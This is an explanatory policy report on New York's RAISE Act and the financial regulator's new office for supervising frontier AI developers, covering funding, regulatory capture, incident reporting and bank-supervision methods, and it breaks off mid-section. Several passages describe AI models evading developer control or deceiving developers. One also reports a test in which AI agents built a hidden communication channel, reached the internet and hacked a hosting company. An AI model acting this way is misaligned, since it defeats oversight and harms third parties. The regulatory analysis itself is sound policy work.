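# Which regulator should oversee AI models, and should AI companies pay for it?

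## What is being supervised, and what has to be decided?

From 1 January 2027, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which oversees the state's banks and insurers, will also oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers that must register by that date, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the developers will pay for their own oversight. Other governments have chosen different bodies to do this work and different ways to fund it.

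Supervision here means continuing oversight of a company through registration, reports, questions and inspections. Unlike a prosecutor, who usually gets involved after a violation, a supervisor is supposed to be there beforehand.

### Developers and users

The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models, a term with a loose meaning and a legal one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; the models behind chatbots are examples. Nobody can reliably predict dangerous capabilities before training a model, and later testing does not find all of them. Their definition was therefore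 too imprecise for a regulator to use, as they conceded, and they suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first stand-in.

New York's law takes that approach. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on the "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is crude because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, better data and better algorithms can also produce a state-of-the-art model. A developer that built one with less computing would fall outside the law, however dangerous the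 model was.

Much AI regulation applies to the organizations that use models rather than the companies that develop them. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, a first in the United States according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), regulates the automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient notes still answers to its health regulator, and a bank that uses one to screen loan applications still answers to its banking supervisor. DFS already does this kind of work. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* describes the New York regulator's warning to banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments. There the duty applies to the companies DFS already supervises, whereas under the RAISE Act it applies to the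 developer. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that DFS's new authority covers large AI developers generally, not just those in financial services. DFS will therefore do both jobs, which makes them easy to confuse, but its skill at supervising companies that use AI doesn't prove that it can supervise developers well.

Sector regulators are the obvious choice to oversee users of AI models, because governments have long divided regulation by industry. Developers don't fit neatly into that division. A bank examiner sees a model only where a bank uses it, and the same model may be writing code for a power company or answering a chemistry student's questions. Anderljung and colleagues consider sector rules valuable but argue that they don't fully cover the most severe risks. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, so a regulator cannot know beforehand which sector will encounter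 them. Users keep finding ways around the safeguards that developers build in. Models also spread, because developers publish them, thieves steal them and rivals reproduce them. The criminals or hostile states that might exploit a dangerous model hold no license that an agency could threaten to revoke. Some risks arise before a model has any outside users, because a thief can steal it or its developer can lose control of it while it is still inside the company.

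Somebody therefore has to supervise the developer itself. An attorney general or a consumer protection agency has the same authority over a developer as over any other company, but neither specializes in reviewing safety tests. The agencies that do employ supervisors mostly use them to oversee other things.

### What a supervisor does

The RAISE Act is a useful example because it sets out most of a supervisor's tasks in one place. The supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of DFS.

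A large frontier developer must first register by filing a statement with its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, and must renew it at least every two years. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This looks like a license, except that the Act sets no safety standard that a developer must meet before filing.

The developer must also publish a safety framework, which describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces the danger, guards unreleased models against theft and uses outside assessors. The company writes the framework itself and then has to comply with it. The supervisor's reading of the framework matters because a vague one is hard to violate, and noticing the vagueness takes technical knowledge. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, defend a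 similar division of labor for the early years of AI regulation. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. But they also want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely, and they call for an urgent build-up of regulators' capacity. Without those two conditions, the approach comes close to self-regulation.

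A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or having good reason to believe so. The term is defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers also send DIGIT a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

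The Act requires each large developer to name people to receive DIGIT's inquiries, but it does not explicitly require the developer to answer them. It lets DIGIT write rules that require further reports.

Some supervisors can also test the product or order someone else to test it. The RAISE Act grants neither power. It requires large developers to summarize their own risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it sets no minimum for outside evaluators' involvement. DIGIT will therefore depend mostly on what developers tell it. The lack of testing powers is a serious gap if Anderljung and colleagues are right that capabilities are often hard to understand without intensive testing.

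The last task is punishment, which New York splits between DIGIT and the Attorney General. After a hearing, DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to register or files false information. For more serious violations, such as an unreported incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's own framework, the Attorney General has to sue. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit for these cases on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Because DIGIT reads the developers' files, the Attorney General depends a good deal on what DIGIT notices and passes on.

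### Body, powers and money

A legislature that wants this work done has to decide which body will do it, what powers that body will have, and who will pay for it. Laws tend to settle these questions together, but they are easy to separate. Three American regulators, for example, all write rules, carry out inspections and impose fines, but they are funded differently. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which oversees workplaces, runs on money that Congress votes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactors, recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers, is a private body that the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. A legislature could likewise give DIGIT's present powers to a tax-funded institute, or keep the industry funding and add a power to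 test models.

"Industry-funded" is too coarse a label, because it covers both levies and fees. An appropriation is money that a legislature votes to an agency for a set period, usually out of general taxes. A levy is a share of the regulator's running costs that every company it oversees must pay. New York has chosen a levy, which the statute calls an assessment. Under the Act's section on registration, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), DFS charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A fee for service pays for a single task, as when a drug company pays the US Food and Drug Administration to review an application for a new medicine.

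These arrangements give a regulator reasons to please different people. An agency funded by fees for service earns more when companies bring it more business. A levy is based on the agency's costs, so a developer cannot reduce it by releasing fewer models, although it can complain to the legislature about the bill. An agency funded by appropriation takes no money from the companies but depends on lawmakers, whom the companies can lobby for a smaller agency budget. The formula for dividing New York's costs will also matter, because only a handful of developers will share them.

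### Capture, and how one would know

The usual objection to making companies pay for their own regulator is that they will end up controlling it. This objection draws on the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests.

The classic source is a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has gone by that name ever since. On this account, industries sometimes want cash from the state but more often want protection from competitors. Stigler's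 main example was trucking. In the early 1930s all 48 American states limited the weight of trucks, and the limits were looser where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Railroads were not the only interest involved, since limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good.

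If Stigler's argument holds for AI, large developers will welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford. New York's revenue threshold makes its rules less of a barrier, since start-ups with revenue below $500 million neither register nor pay the levy.

Stigler inferred who controlled regulation from who gained by it, and that inference has drawn a lot of criticism. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain more broadly that scholars have too often relied on good stories instead of evidence. Their best illustration is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission could be made useful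 to the railroads. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they had.

Carpenter and Moss's own definition, reproduced in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is much stricter. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, because of "the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision does not qualify. A regulator that fails because it is ignorant or short of staff does not seem to qualify either, even if companies profit from the failure. A new AI office could therefore easily be weak without being captured.

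Industry can influence a regulator through money, information and people. Money includes lobbying and campaign finance, both of which appear in ProMarket's (2021) account of Stigler's theory, as well as the regulator's budget, so a tax-funded agency can be influenced too. Information is probably the more pressing worry in AI. Schuett and colleagues assume in their proposals that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and a regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on the people who built it. Independent advice is also hard to separate from the industry, because the contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Such advice may still be right, but a regulator with no experts of its own would struggle to judge it.

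The third channel is the movement of people between agency and industry. An agency that needs scarce skills recruits from the companies it oversees, and its officials may hope for jobs there later. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior post at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in such cases but stress that this is far from proof. DIGIT has barely begun to face the problem, since its first full-time hire came in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

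Proving regulatory capture would require showing that the regulator decided differently than it would have without the industry's influence, that the industry gained, and that the public lost. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* shows how awkward each of these steps is. Suppose an industry persuades a regulator to replace a rule that would cost it tens of billions of dollars with one that costs billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet but worse off than with no regulation at all, so whether it gained depends on the comparison. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose written into the statute can serve as the measure of the public interest, and treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

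If DIGIT began to tolerate incident reports that arrived a week late, that alone would prove little, because an office with few staff might have failed to chase them. The case that developers had influenced DIGIT would be stronger if letters showed them asking for leniency, if officials had dropped an earlier, stricter view after receiving those letters, and if DIGIT kept tolerating late reports while the public lost the prompt warning that the 72-hour rule is meant to provide. Even then, the levy might not be the cause. Finding out would require comparing regulators with similar duties and different funding, to see whether those funded by companies give way more often.

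## How did New York's financial regulator come to oversee AI developers?

DFS had no role in the AI bill that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025. The sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted developers to send their safety documents to the Attorney General and to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. DFS gained a role six months later, when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature over her terms for signing the bill.

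### From the legislature's bill to the final Act

The bill did not reach Hochul until December. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can agree to sign it if lawmakers promptly pass changes, known as chapter amendments. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes her as an active user of these amendments. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but objected in her approval message that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Under the agreed changes, developers would publish safety frameworks that followed standard criteria and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

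The negotiations mostly favored developers. The legislature's bill had set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for repeated ones, and Hochul got these cut to $1 million and $3 million. Technology companies lobbied hard, according to Berman and Oberfield, and also won wording that made only the more egregious acts reportable. Some wanted the reporting deadline extended to the 15 days that California allows, but they did not get this. The industry therefore helped to shape the office's powers before anyone worked there, although a single round of lobbying would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

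Lawmakers introduced the amendments as a new bill on 8 January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the text she had signed in December and added a new article 44-B to the state's General Business Law. It also moved the start date from ninety days after the original bill became law to 1 January 2027.

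### Why DFS?

Nobody seems to have publicly explained why DFS was chosen. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the governor's side proposed it. DFS was not in the legislators' bill but appeared in the amendments that Hochul insisted on. In January her office told Bloomberg Government that the new AI office would sit under DFS, as *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reports. A legislator could still have suggested DFS during the negotiations.

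There does not seem to be an official reason on record for choosing DFS either. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is a good reason to let some agency write detailed rules, but not to choose DFS in particular. The legislature found that incident reports must reach "the government" promptly, but sending them to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have met that requirement too.

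Three things may have influenced the negotiators, though these are guesses about their motives. DFS told the New York State Assembly that it runs entirely on assessments from the companies it regulates and takes nothing from the state's General Fund, so it already knew how to charge an industry for the cost of overseeing it. The law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. DFS also had a senior official, Kaitlin Asrow, who had spent four years running its research and innovation division and overseeing virtual-currency companies, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Harris to Depart* (2025).

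The people who commented on the law mostly didn't address the choice of DFS as regulator. In Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*, Bores presents the signing as a defeat for the president's attempts to block such laws, and Gounardes attacks "Big tech oligarchs" who put profits ahead of safety, but neither discusses DFS. According to Berman and Oberfield, the sponsors had hoped for broader regulation than DFS received the power to carry out, but this complaint concerns the agency's powers rather than its selection.

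The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the law's alignment with California's in its December statement (2025). In its January statement (2026), it called the planned AI office "a forward-thinking move" that would give businesses a clear and consistent framework, but it took no position on which department should house the office. Berman and Oberfield, who question in their headline whether the law goes far enough, called the penalties modest but did not object to DFS. The decision to put AI developers under a financial regulator therefore seems to have passed with little public debate.

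Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, and she intended it to do more than implement the RAISE Act. The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) describes it as "a central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". The National Law Review, in *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), likewise expected it to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws. The Act creates an unnamed office within DFS with the narrower job of implementing article 44-B. The office reports to the superintendent, who heads DFS. The levy on developers covers only the cost of that article, so any other work DIGIT takes on, such as children's safety online, will need other funding.

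### What the office can require

When a large frontier developer registers, it files a disclosure statement about its ownership with DIGIT. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have no such owner. The developer must renew the statement early if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes the list of registered developers without their contact details.

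**Incident reports.** The duty to report within 72 hours depends heavily on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

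- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm that results from such a risk is a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights also counts, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth kind of incident is certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.

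Applying these definitions takes a lot of judgment, as a real case shows. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure AI agents' hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

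If the Act had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report this, one of the year's most alarming AI incidents. Nobody died or was hurt, as far as is known, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for reporting would have been deception. The test measured hacking, so the Act's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had used "deceptive techniques" against it, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could answer no to either question in good faith, and DIGIT might then receive no incident report.

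The report can be brief, but it must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too, although DIGIT has to review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. DIGIT may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

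Developers' summaries of the risk from using their own models internally could cover some of what the incident definition misses. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages that risk, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. The summaries are usually due every three months, but a developer can ask DIGIT for another reasonable schedule, and DWT advises large developers to consider asking for a less frequent one. DIGIT's response to such requests will be an early test of how firm it is, because three months is already a long time in AI development and the Act lets the office refuse.

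DIGIT must restrict these summaries to authorized staff, but it can share them with other government bodies. Narayan proposes doing so through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If that works, it would be a practical advantage of choosing DFS, though nobody seems to have cited it at the time.

DIGIT may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the Act, so New York can adjust its requirements without returning to the legislature each time. DWT points out that California's law gives its responsible agency no such broad power. The Act suggests some uses for the power, such as requiring more information after an incident or making developers send their frameworks to the office. At present, a developer only has to publish its framework on its website.

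How far the power extends is less clear. Alston & Bird say DFS is responsible for setting safety standards for frontier models, but that is a generous reading, because all the additional requirements the Act mentions concern information. A developer could plausibly challenge a rule that limited how dangerous its models could be.

If the US government creates its own system for reporting AI incidents, DIGIT can recognize it, provided its requirements are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal system instead, which avoids duplicate paperwork. The developer must still send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government, and a breach of the federal standard counts as a violation of New York law. This option applies only to incident reports, so developers would still have to register, publish frameworks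 and submit their internal-use summaries.

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report will contain anonymized totals of the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes DIGIT recommends to the Act. It may not reveal trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. Because DIGIT will supervise so few developers, it may struggle to describe an incident in detail without identifying the company.

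### What the office cannot do

DIGIT has no power to test models, and developers don't need its approval to release them. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, so DIGIT may first learn about the model when everyone else does. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the summary alarms DIGIT's staff, they can ask questions, refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General, or recommend a stronger law. The Act doesn't let them order the developer to delay, recall or change the model.

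The Act bans a large developer from operating in New York if it has not registered or has not paid its share of the costs. This strong prohibition enforces the Act's least important duties. Whether a company may release a model depends on registration and payment, however dangerous or harmless the model is.

A developer's own framework restrains it indirectly. If a company has promised in its framework not to release a model that exceeds some level of risk, and releases one anyway, the Attorney General can sue it for breaking the promise. But the company can also rewrite the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The Act's wording therefore appears to let a company loosen a promise, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later.

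DIGIT also lacks some of an inspector's ordinary powers. Article 44-B does not expressly let it enter a developer's offices or compel the developer to hand over documents. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full versions for five years. The Act does not expressly entitle DIGIT to read those versions, which seems a strange omission since it requires developers to keep them. DIGIT could try to fill the gap with a regulation.

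### Two enforcers

The Act divides punishment between DIGIT and the Attorney General, and DIGIT gets the small cases. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue. For unpaid assessments, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to what the company owes, but the Act sets no daily fine. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might be able to use one to stop an unregistered developer from operating.

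The Attorney General can seek penalties up to a set maximum, depending on the severity of the violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation is 0.6% of a year's revenue, while the legislature's original $30 million would have been 6%. The percentage is even smaller for the largest developers. However, penalties for separate violations can add up, and a developer might lose more money from customers leaving after a public lawsuit over a concealed incident than from the penalties.

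The Act requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents and to be truthful about catastrophic risk. But the section on violations lets the Attorney General seek penalties only from large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would be breaking the law, but article 44-B provides no penalty for it. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act either.

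Attorney General Letitia James's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will handle these cases among many others. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) lists its other responsibilities, including laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made or altered with AI. The unit will also draft policy proposals and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office. Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring when James announced it in November, according to EconoTimes.

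The Attorney General has one source of information that does not pass through DIGIT. In September, Spangler reports, James's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. An employee who thought their company had wrongly decided not to report an incident could report it there. The portal makes the Attorney General somewhat less dependent on what DIGIT notices, but only if employees are willing to use it.

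### Building the office

DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul introduced on 21 September 2026 as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler. That experience is useful for comparing companies' conduct with their written promises, but the office will need to find expertise in training and testing frontier models elsewhere.

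Gilman had existing staff to draw on. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. The state's Office of Information Technology Services is also involved, as is the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which would have received developers' documents under the original bill. The state does not seem to have published how many staff DIGIT has, so it is hard to tell whether the office is ready.

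Staffing is a common problem for states that take on AI work. Fox-Sowell cites a November 2026 report by an association of state chief information officers in which 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly manage their own governments' use of AI, so their situation is only loosely comparable to DIGIT's. The levy should give DIGIT a budget, but it does not ensure that qualified people will apply.

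The registration portal opened on 10 November, a little over seven weeks before the deadline. DIGIT does not appear to have issued any regulations under the Act yet. Developers can comply without them because the statute sets out the main duties in some detail, but several questions remain that only DIGIT can answer in advance, such as when an AI agent's unauthorized behavior during a test counts as deceiving its developer.

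The office's powers may also grow soon. In September, Hochul said she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act and that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. On 24 November, as she signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots, she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

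### The federal threat

The federal government could still take away much of this authority. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, and states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money, Government Technology reports. DWT considered the New York and California laws possible prime targets. The order does not itself repeal state laws, and Berman and Oberfield regarded the constitutional basis for the threatened lawsuits as an open question. Fox-Sowell's 18 November 2026 account of the ASSET unit mentions no federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act. An act of Congress would be a more serious threat, because a valid federal statute can override state law. The main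 proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. In mid-November it was still a discussion draft, not yet formally introduced, and New York was continuing to register developers.

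## What does a financial regulator bring to AI oversight, and what does it lack?

DFS oversees more than 3,000 financial institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, including 15 banks whose failure could damage the global economy, Insurance Journal reported in March 2025. That work has given it methods for getting information from large companies with good lawyers, and some of these would help a great deal in overseeing AI developers. Generally, the methods for checking whether a company keeps its promises need little adapting, but those for measuring how risky its business is have to be rebuilt almost from scratch.

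### On-site examination

Bank examiners request documents, visit the bank, interview staff and pull a sample of loan files to see whether the bank followed its own lending policy. They then list what the bank must fix and come back later to check. New York's banking law also lets DFS demand records and question people under oath.

This would work well on a frontier developer. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that before employees start using a new model, it will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. An examiner could pick one model and ask for the test logs, the date employees first had access and the messages approving that access. If employees had access a week before the tests, the company broke its promise. The examiner could see that without knowing any biology, but still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good.

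DIGIT did not get this tool, because DFS's powers of examination come from the laws on banks, insurers and other financial companies. That weakens the case for choosing DFS, because its experience with inspections is worth much less if it cannot inspect AI developers. A proposed second RAISE Act could change this. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how developers build models, and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors.

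*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. The playbook is for examining banks that use AI, so it would help DIGIT mainly as a model for writing a playbook for examining AI developers.

Examiners must also be free to criticize what they find. Federal banking regulators recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged them to reverse the change because of the growing risks from AI. New York can set its own policy, but a later governor or superintendent could restrict examiners in the same way.

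### Keeping secrets

Banks tell their examiners things they would never publish. New York law keeps examination reports and related correspondence confidential unless the superintendent decides that releasing them would serve the public. One reason, specific to banking, is that news of a bank's weakness can start a run and destroy a bank that might have survived. AI developers don't have this problem, because customers who switch to a competitor after reading about a dangerous model don't make the model more dangerous.

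Other reasons for secrecy do apply to AI. An account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the feat. A developer that expects every report to end up in the news may also describe incidents as vaguely as it can, or decide that they don't have to be reported. DFS staff have long experience handling confidential material, which a new agency would have to build up.

Secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) objects to the exemption from public-records law, and the complaint has some merit. When a bank fails, outsiders can at least see the failure and ask what its supervisors knew. An AI office might be lenient for years without outsiders noticing, because most of the incidents it mishandled would never become public.

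### Sharing reports with other states

In Lawfare in September 2026, Keshav Narayan proposed that New York share confidential reports on AI risks with other states, without publishing them, through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about what happens inside AI companies, which often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. New York will receive reports about some of these risks, but other states will not.

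State financial regulators have long needed such platforms, because a mortgage lender or money transmitter may hold licenses in dozens of states. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, runs two. Companies use the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System to apply for licenses and update them, so that each state can see the same record. Examiners use the State Examination System to request documents from a company, record their findings and share work with colleagues elsewhere. Access depends on who the user is and which agency they work for. DIGIT could share an AI report the same way, by uploading it, choosing which agencies may open it and recording who does.

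New York law already allows DIGIT to share incident reports with other government bodies. Regulators elsewhere, at least in California, should be able to understand the reports, because the two states' laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If a developer took the full 72 hours to report in New York and the full 15 days in California, New York could warn California 12 days before the developer's report to California arrived.

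Keeping the material confidential once another state receives it is more difficult. Federal law preserves the confidentiality of material that regulators share through the licensing system, but only covers sharing with officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which oversees neither. New York's exemption from its own public-records law doesn't bind other states either, so a journalist in another state might be able to obtain records that are exempt in New York. New York could ask for a written promise of confidentiality before sending anything, but the receiving agency would have to follow its own state's law. Some states might therefore still need new legislation.

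Security is another worry. Reports on how frontier models misbehave, or how thieves gained access to them, would interest foreign intelligence services much more than the average mortgage lender's file, and each additional state with access adds people who can open them. DIGIT could send a short warning and withhold the technical details, but the other states would then learn less.

The benefit also depends on which state receives the information. California already requires developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York's schedule matches California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Sharing those summaries with California would add little. A state with no AI law would learn much more, but it may have nobody assigned to read them. The proposal looks most useful for urgent warnings, because even an official with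 no background in AI could alert hospitals or power companies.

### Licenses and owners

A company that wants a financial license has to tell DFS who owns and runs it and show that it has enough money. DFS can refuse to grant the license. Under the BitLicense, DFS's license for virtual-currency businesses, a company also needs written approval before a new owner takes control and before it introduces a materially new product.

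DFS's ownership checks would carry over well to AI oversight. DFS knows how to trace an investor through a chain of holding companies, and it matters who controls a frontier developer because an owner might be able to gain access to the model's weights or push for a hasty release. The RAISE Act requires owners' names to be disclosed for this or a similar reason, but it does not expressly give DIGIT the power to reject an owner.

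Product approval is much harder to copy. If DFS refuses a bank for having too little capital, it can point to a ratio, and the bank can work out how much more to raise. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a frontier model is. DFS could require approval before each release, but its staff would have to decide case by case what counts as safe enough, with billions of dollars depending on each decision.

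### The cybersecurity rule

DFS's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, is probably the best evidence that the agency can regulate technology. The 2017 rule requires financial companies to assess their risks, appoint a chief information security officer, control who has access to sensitive data, and test their own defenses. The largest must also have their security programs independently audited. In her February 2026 testimony to the legislature, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow called the rule the first of its kind in the nation and said DFS had finished phasing in amendments to it in November 2025 (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*).

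Registering with DIGIT does not by itself bring an AI developer under the rule. The rule applies to companies that need authorization under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, whereas the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. Most of the rule would still suit AI developers. For example, it requires companies to protect business information whose disclosure would seriously harm them, which clearly includes a model's weights.

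A financial company must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a qualifying cybersecurity incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the cybersecurity rule has a much lower threshold. For example, an incident qualifies if it is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of the company's normal operations, even if nobody is hurt. DFS therefore already has a system for receiving urgent reports and staff who know what to ask next.

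Even this threshold might not cover the theft of an AI model's weights. Copying the weights leaves the developer's systems running as before, so the developer could argue that its operations had suffered no material harm. A rule for AI developers would need to list the theft of weights as an incident in its own right, whatever the thief does with them afterwards.

The rule's annual certification might be the most useful thing to borrow. Each April, the company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign a statement saying whether the company materially complied during the previous year. A similar statement about an AI company's safety framework would make it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody told them about skipped tests. DIGIT might be able to require one under its existing rulemaking power, because the requirement would be a demand for information.

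### How banks check their models

For decades, banks have used mathematical models to predict which borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. Bank supervisors have a well-developed method for checking these models, and at first it seems to be what an AI regulator needs.

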